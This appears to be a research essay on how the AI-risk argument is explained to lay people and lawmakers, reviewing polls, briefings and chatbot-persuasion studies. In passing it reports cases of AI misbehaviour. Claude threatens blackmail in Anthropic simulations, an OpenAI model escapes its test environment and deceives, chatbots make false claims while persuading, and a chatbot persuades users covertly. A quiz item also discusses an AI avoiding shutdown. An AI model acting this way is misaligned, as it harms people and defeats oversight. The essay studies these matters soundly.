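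A somewhat longer version doesn't solve this. Alexander gives the basic case in about 70 words. He and MIRI both accept it, but they recommend very different things. Moderates like Alexander put the risk of catastrophe at perhaps 5, 15 or 30%, and want to keep companies honest, support the more responsible ones and study how AI systems form goals. Alexander thinks MIRI's estimate is around 95–99%, and MIRI wants to stop the research. Similarly, *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies*, a collection of responses to the book, reports that the book's authors put the chance of survival at roughly 0.5–2%.

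If the moderates' measures prevented a third of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen, they would reduce a 15% risk to 10%, but a 98% risk only to about 65%. Someone who accepts the basic case but has no idea of the probability can't tell which situation they are in, and the shorter versions in the table don't give a figure.

Zhang's article mentions regulation, safety research and an international slowdown or pause, without choosing among them. Leaving out disagreements with other writers makes the article easier to read, but those disagreements are often about policy. The 8,000-word primer calls for governments to act but leaves open whether they should impose a total ban or start a "Manhattan project", a large government program to build the technology, so a reader could finish it and support either one.

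A distorted version of the argument can lead readers to support the wrong policy, rather than just leave them undecided. The commenter who blamed corporate greed gave readers a reason to change who controls AI companies, which wouldn't help if nobody knows how to give an AI the right goals. Axios correctly lists two dangers, that people will use powerful AI as a weapon and that they will lose control of it. But a reader who remembers only its warning about bad actors making biological or chemical weapons would mainly want to keep AI away from those people. The book has "anyone" in its title because it argues that powerful AI would be dangerous no matter who built it.

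The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a six-word version of the argument. *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, a largely favorable review, points out that the text often adds a condition: everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence *with techniques like those available today*. Someone who has seen only the cover would reasonably want to ban superintelligence forever, but with the condition, a ban makes sense until better techniques exist. Alexander reports that Yudkowsky and Soares expect their ban to last decades, not forever, and that they suggest using the time to enhance human intelligence and put the enhanced people to work on AI safety.

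Even the book doesn't give readers enough to judge the policy it proposes. Transformer thought the book should have said much more about why lawmakers should choose these measures and why other proposals would fail. Alexander wanted to know how anyone would get the major powers to agree. The semi-outsider would instantly press a pause button that had no side effects, but thought a treaty was hopelessly weak for a danger of this size. The reviewer was surprised that the book made so many comparisons to nuclear weapons but never mentioned the Baruch Plan, an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control after the Second World War. That plan failed in conditions the reviewer considered much more favorable.

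## What happened when lay audiences were given the argument

Reviewers or commenters noticed most of the losses described so far, and people who review books about AI risk aren't typical lay readers. Several groups have given the argument, or something like it, to ordinary people or to lawmakers and recorded what happened. The formats range from one paragraph in an online poll to a 45-minute meeting. Nearly all the projects measured whether people changed their minds, but hardly any checked what they had understood.

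### One paragraph each

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports on four small polls that used the shortest texts, with about 570 Americans in total. Each person estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered. They then read one of eleven texts, said whether they understood it, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave a second estimate. Ten texts were arguments for AI risk. The eleventh was a control, which had the same introduction but argued only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production.

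In the main poll of 500 people, about 100 (20%) raised their estimate, about 75 (15%) lowered it and 65% gave the same answer again. If those who changed their answers had been equally likely to move up or down, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 7% of the time. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points.

Readers rated the control text the third most compelling of the eleven, ahead of eight real arguments, but it ranked third from the bottom at raising their estimates of the risk. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero. So people's ratings are weak evidence of whether an argument gave them a reason to worry. The ranking of the arguments is also unreliable, because each text had only about 45 readers.

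The first poll had listed counterarguments under each argument. Of its 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimate and only 7 raised it, which would happen by chance about one time in 80. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. The removal plausibly explains the difference, but the polls used different people at different times, so something else may have changed too. A reader who sees an argument followed by several unanswered objections may reasonably conclude that the objections outweigh it. A commenter suggested adding a reply to each objection, which would be fairer, but a writer with 300 words has no room for that. A short text that honestly includes the objections could therefore leave people less worried than no text at all.

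It is also unclear what these estimates mean. The average was 24% and the median 11%, which are high for people who had mostly not studied the subject, and estimates were lower when people chose from a row of buttons than when they used a slider or typed a number. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. Only 6% of the voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of the voters called extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, which is more than nine in ten of those who called it likely. Someone who really expected to die from AI would presumably rank it higher. If a stated probability has so little to do with what people care about, a change of one or two points in it is hard to interpret.

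Stories seem to have a more consistent effect than arguments. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports that 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one story about AI risk, and every story raised concern. But a story can make a danger feel real without explaining why developers would fail to prevent it.

### Seven pages of warnings

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms affects how people see it. Four groups of Americans with no background in computer science read seven or eight pages about chatbots or recommendation systems, with two versions for each topic. One version about chatbots, for example, said that nobody fully understands how the models "think", while the other said that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind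 them. These differences in wording had little or no effect on readers' opinions.

A fifth group read what the researchers called the Doomsday packet. It contained excerpts from the Center for AI Safety's overview of catastrophic risks, a newspaper article about Hinton leaving Google, and a report by Anthropic on simulations in which AI models behaved like disloyal employees. In one simulation, Anthropic's model Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair. The analysis included 97 of the group's 100 people. On five-point scales, their average rating of AI's effect on society fell from 2.25 to 1.85, and their confidence in safety testing fell from 2.17 to 1.85.

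Among the Doomsday readers, agreement that humans could lose control of AI fell slightly, from 3.21 to 3.07, a result Hou and colleagues class as inconclusive. But the statements readers rated before and after the packet were different. The first were mild, such as that AI can influence opinions, and the later ones were stronger, such as that humans may become unable to turn advanced AI off. The four other groups rated the same statements, and their agreement fell by between 0.29 and 0.75. The average fall was about 0.35 among those who read about chatbots and 0.72 among those who read about recommendation systems, so agreement fell roughly 0.2 to 0.6 points less among the Doomsday readers. Hou and colleagues didn't test this comparison, but it suggests that the packet raised concern about losing control.

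So a single reading session can change opinions, at least for an hour, but nobody asked these readers again later. Besides the four-step argument, the packet covered many other dangers, including false information online, so the study can't show which part of the packet made people more negative.

### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026 Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a 35-minute conversation afterward, the physicist Greg Kestin raised objections he had collected from colleagues and people in AI safety. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared anonymous surveys from before and after the event. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys.

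They estimated the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change, because people chose among seven ranges and the median jumped from the middle of one to the middle of the next. Most people, 61%, chose the same range twice. How far people moved depended on how much they said they had already known:

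| Had heard about the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(One other person had heard nothing at all.)

Newcomers' views probably shifted most because more of the evening was new to them. Unlike the readers in AI Impacts' first poll, they heard objections together with replies, and none of them became less worried. But the "60%" here is nine people, and the "20% of experts" is two. The survey also asked about prior knowledge only after the event, so people who had just changed their minds may have decided in hindsight that they hadn't known much.

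The audience had also chosen to spend an evening on a book with this title. Their median estimate before Soares spoke was already 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Newcomers arrived with about the same estimates as everyone else, so they were worried before they knew much of the argument.

Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If they left because they were unconvinced, the remaining sample is too favorable. If all 40 had kept their original estimates, the average rise would have been about 4.4 points instead of 6.4. The study had no comparison group, people may have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker they had just applauded, and that speaker was one of the study's two authors. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these problems.

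### Briefings for lawmakers

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, has probably explained the danger to more lawmakers than anyone else. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2026) describes 140 introductory meetings in the United Kingdom between September 2024 and February 2026. The briefers met parliamentarians in 126 of these meetings and only staff in the other 14. The parliamentarians came from the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

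Few of the lawmakers knew much about AI. An earlier account, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025), estimated that 80–85% were only somewhat familiar with it, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. One staff member said ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, and not very good ones. A typical briefing took 45 minutes, and the full argument with three objections seemed to need only 26, so there was time to explain a good deal.

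At the end, the briefers asked lawmakers to support a short statement. It says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and heads of AI companies consider extinction from AI a global priority, that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and that Britain should introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI. Staff and MPs who saw it early predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By May 2025, a third of the lawmakers briefed had signed, and by February 2026 the statement had more than 100 supporters.

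lgonza (2026), who co-wrote a comparison of ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, puts the total at 125 by early May, after more than 160 meetings. About 48.5% of politicians who hadn't supported the campaign before their meeting went on to do so. The comparison comes from members of a group that works with ControlAI, and it openly states this conflict of interest.

If both rates are based on the same kind of meeting, the first 70 or so meetings produced about 23 supporters and all 160 produced about 78. That would mean around 55 supporters came from the last 90 meetings, or six in ten, nearly double the earlier rate. But some lawmakers from the early meetings may have signed late.

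The briefers did improve their explanations. They replaced jargon, explained more of the preceding steps before introducing a strange idea, and looked for sentences that a lawmaker could repeat to a constituent. They learned to ask about unspoken assumptions, such as one parliamentarian's belief that a company's board would stop any AI that posed unacceptable risks. They began explaining early that an AI can scheme without being conscious or evil. After a parliamentarian interrupted to ask what anyone could do about the problem, García Martínez started mentioning practical steps much sooner.

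But much else changed in those months. García Martínez reports that recruiting became easier after 40 or 50 lawmakers had signed, because supporters introduced their colleagues and others felt safer joining people they trusted. Constituents wrote to their MPs, and sexualized deepfakes made AI a more urgent topic in Parliament. Any of these could have raised the rate even if the explanations had stayed the same.

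García Martínez treats a public signature as a sign that a lawmaker understands the problem. A signature is better evidence than a polite remark at the end of a meeting, because signing carries political risk, but a lawmaker could sign for reasons largely unrelated to the four steps. The briefers also argue that AI companies should have to show that their systems are safe before the public uses them, as companies already must for bridges, medicines and aircraft. This is a sensible argument for regulation, but someone could accept it without understanding why an AI might seek power.

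### Why an appeal to experts came last in one place and first in another

The briefings open with the Center for AI Safety's statement and its list of signatories. But in AI Impacts' poll, the argument from expert opinion was less effective at raising estimates than any other text, including the one about music.

A commenter on the poll pointed out a probable reason. The text gave 5% as an example of how likely experts think extinction is, and many readers' own estimates had started higher. Someone who began at the average of 24% and gave the experts' figure equal weight would move down to 14.5%. That person would have understood the text and responded sensibly. The statement that ControlAI shows lawmakers contains no number, so it can't lower anyone's estimate in this way.

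The appeal to experts also serves a different purpose in a meeting than in a poll. García Martínez observes that if a policy adviser says AI could cause extinction, the lawmaker asks how, and the adviser has no particular authority to answer. If the lawmaker has just read that Hinton and the heads of the leading AI companies are worried, the natural question is why, and the adviser can spend the rest of the meeting answering it. People in the poll read about the experts but got no explanation of the experts' reasons.

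Lawmakers may also value the list because they have to defend their positions in public. It is much safer to tell a newspaper "Nobel Prize winners are worried about this" than "I think AI may kill us all."

Still, nobody has compared these briefings with ones that begin differently, so the list may contribute less than the briefers believe. It also matters who the experts are. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of American focus groups. In the first, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives didn't. The second script replaced the warnings with a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked other systems and acted deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of it, many were horrified,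 and catastrophic risks no longer seemed implausible to them.

The second script also differed in other ways, such as including an admission that the subject sounds like science fiction, and focus groups are too small to measure an effect. Still, listeners don't have to trust someone who sells AI to accept a real event as evidence. Participants also supported all six safety policies presented in the first round whether or not they worried about catastrophe, which is another reason not to treat a lawmaker's signature as strong evidence of understanding.

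### Conversations with a chatbot

Briefing people one at a time is slow. A chatbot could answer millions of people's questions at once, and experiments on political persuasion suggest that this might work well. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. A conversation with GPT-4o, which usually lasted around nine minutes, moved opinions 41% more than a 200-word message by the same model, and with GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. A month after the GPT-4o conversations, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

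Giving the chatbot information about each listener beforehand, such as their existing opinion and their reasons for it, added less than half a percentage point to its persuasive effect on average. Listeners could still raise their own objections, so this doesn't rule out a benefit from adapting to them during the conversation. The number of factual claims in a conversation mattered much more, and each additional claim went with a rise of about 0.3 points.

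A follow-up experiment shows how much persuasion depends on the number of words. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set newer AI models against champion debaters. The AI was more persuasive, even after the debaters had practiced against it and seen what it would have written in their place. Its advantage over these coached debaters disappeared in another group of conversations, where the researchers limited the AI to the length and speed of the debaters' own messages, about 50 words every minute and a half. Without that limit, the AI's messages averaged nearly 300 words, which comes to roughly 1,900 words over six or seven exchanges instead of 330. The longer messages moved opinions about 14 points instead of 10, so extra length helped, but with sharply diminishing returns.

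This is relevant to why explanations of AI risk fail, because a conversation normally allows questions and contains far more words than a leaflet. The first study can't separate the effects of these two differences, but the second suggests that the extra words account for a good part of the benefit.

More persuasion also came with less accuracy. When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue with facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. It also made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, up from fewer than ten. A listener therefore heard about 16 true claims and 10 false ones, instead of at most 8 true and 2 false.

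The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told a different model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model that makes many claims probably runs out of good ones. Newer models may be more accurate, but the result shows a problem with judging an explanation by how much it changes people's opinions, which is the usual measure. The conversation with ten false claims scored higher on that measure.

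Experiments may also overstate how much an argument changes opinions elsewhere. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a study that recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot. For eight weeks, some participants had a version that argued against their view of universal basic income whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. Their opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single open attempt at persuasion inside a survey moved other participants' opinions by 0.36, about ten times as much. Secrecy explains some of the difference, because the covert chatbot had to wait for a suitable moment. But survey participants also have to give the subject their attention, which someone explaining AI risk can't usually require.

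None of these chatbots discussed AI risk. *DeliberationBench* (2026) came closest, because six of its twelve topics concerned how people and AI chatbots interact. Its control group talked to a chatbot about travel, in case simply using one teaches people something about AI. An experiment on AI risk would need the same precaution.

### Did anyone check what people understood?

The climate researchers Ranney and Clark graded people's explanations of the greenhouse effect before and after they read about it. None of the AI risk studies did anything similar. The following is the closest they came.

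| Study | Closest thing to a test of understanding |
|---|---|
| AI Impacts | "Do you understand this argument?" |
| Hou and colleagues | Nine multiple-choice questions about the articles |
| Kestin and Soares | A rating of one's own confidence |
| García Martínez | A public signature |

People are poor judges of their own understanding, so the first answer is weak evidence. Confidence may also be misleading. At Harvard, it rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale among people who had known only a little, more than in any other group. They may have felt surer because they had followed the argument, or because a confident speaker had spent an hour telling them it was right.

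The nine questions are better, and people needed seven correct answers to stay in the study. But the questions test whether someone has read the articles. One asks how Hinton consoles himself for his part in developing AI. Another asks which activities an AI might use to seek power, and lists hacking, gaining resources and influencing politics alongside "playing strategy games to learn leadership". A person could answer that one correctly without opening the article. Hou and colleagues also used the answers only to decide whom to exclude, so they didn't examine whether people who understood more had changed their minds more.

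Persuasion studies, including the comparison of messages by Trippenbach and colleagues, also leave this out. That is reasonable for a campaign that wants signatures or votes. But it means there is hardly any direct evidence on either side of the main disagreement about exposition, which is whether a better text of the same length would teach people much more.

Supporters of ControlAI's campaign have since spoken about superintelligence in parliamentary debates. Researchers could use the public official record to count how many of these speakers gave a reason why developers might lose control, how many only cited experts, and how many got the reason wrong. The sample would be biased, since lawmakers who feel they understand a subject are the most likely to speak about it, but the study would take very little work.

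A better test asks people to apply an idea to a case they haven't seen. He, Shorrer and Xia did this for a narrower question in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025). They asked people to predict what an AI would choose on a user's behalf in a series of economic decisions, such as whether to take a risk or how to treat another person, and paid them more for accurate predictions. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what the participants chose than to what the AI chose. Individual participants also tended to predict that the AI would share their own preferences.

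That is a misconception about alignment, and the researchers could measure it because they knew what the AI had chosen. Asking people in a questionnaire whether they understood alignment would probably not have revealed it.

### An experiment on length and quality

To find out how much of the difficulty comes from short texts and how much from badly written ones, an experimenter has to vary length and quality separately. The simplest design uses ordinary and carefully revised texts, both at 300 and at 2,000 words. All of them are meant to enable a lay reader to say why AI might be dangerous.

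Several writers would produce the ordinary texts, so that the result didn't depend on one person's style. Editors would then revise copies without exceeding the word limit. They would show each draft to a few lay readers, ask what they thought it meant, fix whatever they had misunderstood, and repeat this until changes stopped helping. The editors shouldn't see the final test, or they might write texts that teach people to pass it. Each participant would read one text, chosen at random, and a control group would read something unrelated, such as AI Impacts' text about music.

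Worried experts and sceptics need to agree on the correct answers to the questions, so that a reader who understands the argument and rejects it can get full marks. The questions also need to use examples that don't appear in any of the texts.

| Question | What a good answer would contain |
|---|---|
| A company rewards a cleaning robot whenever its camera sees no dirt, and the robot starts covering the lens. What went wrong? | The robot learned to do what earned the reward, which wasn't what the company wanted. |
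| One AI tries to design gardens and another to prove theorems. Which has a reason to avoid being switched off? | Both, as long as being off would stop them from finishing. |
| An AI behaves well in 10,000 tests. What might its developers still not know? | How it will behave in situations the tests didn't cover, or when it can tell that nobody is testing it. |
| A friend says a machine without feelings can't be dangerous. Does this answer the argument? | No. The argument requires a system that steers toward some outcome, and such a system needn't feel anything. |
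| What discovery would make the argument weaker? | For example, that methods of control which work on today's systems also work on far more capable ones. |

Experts from both sides should take the test first. If they disagree about the answer to a question, that question belongs in a survey of opinion, not a test of understanding. Such questions would also show where the argument is unfinished.

These invented scores out of ten show how the results could tell the first two views apart.

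| Text | If length is the main problem | If poor exposition is the main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 300 words | 3 | 3 |
| Revised, 300 words | 4 | 6 |
| Ordinary, 2,000 words | 7 | 4 |
| Revised, 2,000 words | 8 | 8 |

In the middle column, editing raises the score by only one point at either length, while the extra 1,700 words raise it by four. In the right-hand column, the extra words add little to the score for an ordinary text, but editing adds three points at 300 words and four at 2,000. Readers given the best text score eight in both columns, so an experiment that compared only a bad leaflet with a good essay couldn't show which view was right.

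The experiment wouldn't have to be very large. If scores typically varied by about 2.5 points around the average, 100 readers for each kind of text would usually be enough to detect a one-point difference between two kinds. Testing whether revision helps by one point more at one length than at the other would take about 200 readers for each kind, or 800 in all, plus the control group. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recruited nearly a hundred times as many people to study persuasion.

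The experiment would be more useful if the experimenter paid half the readers to finish and let the other half stop whenever they liked. If the paid readers learned much more from a revised text than from the ordinary one, but most unpaid readers gave up on both after a paragraph, attention would be the bigger obstacle in practice. Every reader should also give an opinion about the risk, separately from the test, and answer both sets of questions again a week later. That would show whether people who understand the argument better are more worried. Field looked for a similar connection among experts but had to rely on their own reports of which concepts they knew.

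The experimenter could also test whether conversation helps for reasons other than its length. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of how AI changes beliefs in conspiracy theories, tested a dialogue against a single message tailored to the reader and against a dialogue about an irrelevant topic, such as cats and dogs. For AI risk, another group could talk to a human or AI tutor who had to stop after 2,000 words. If this group scored no better than people who had read the revised text of the same length, the opportunity to ask questions would matter less than the time a conversation gives the explainer.
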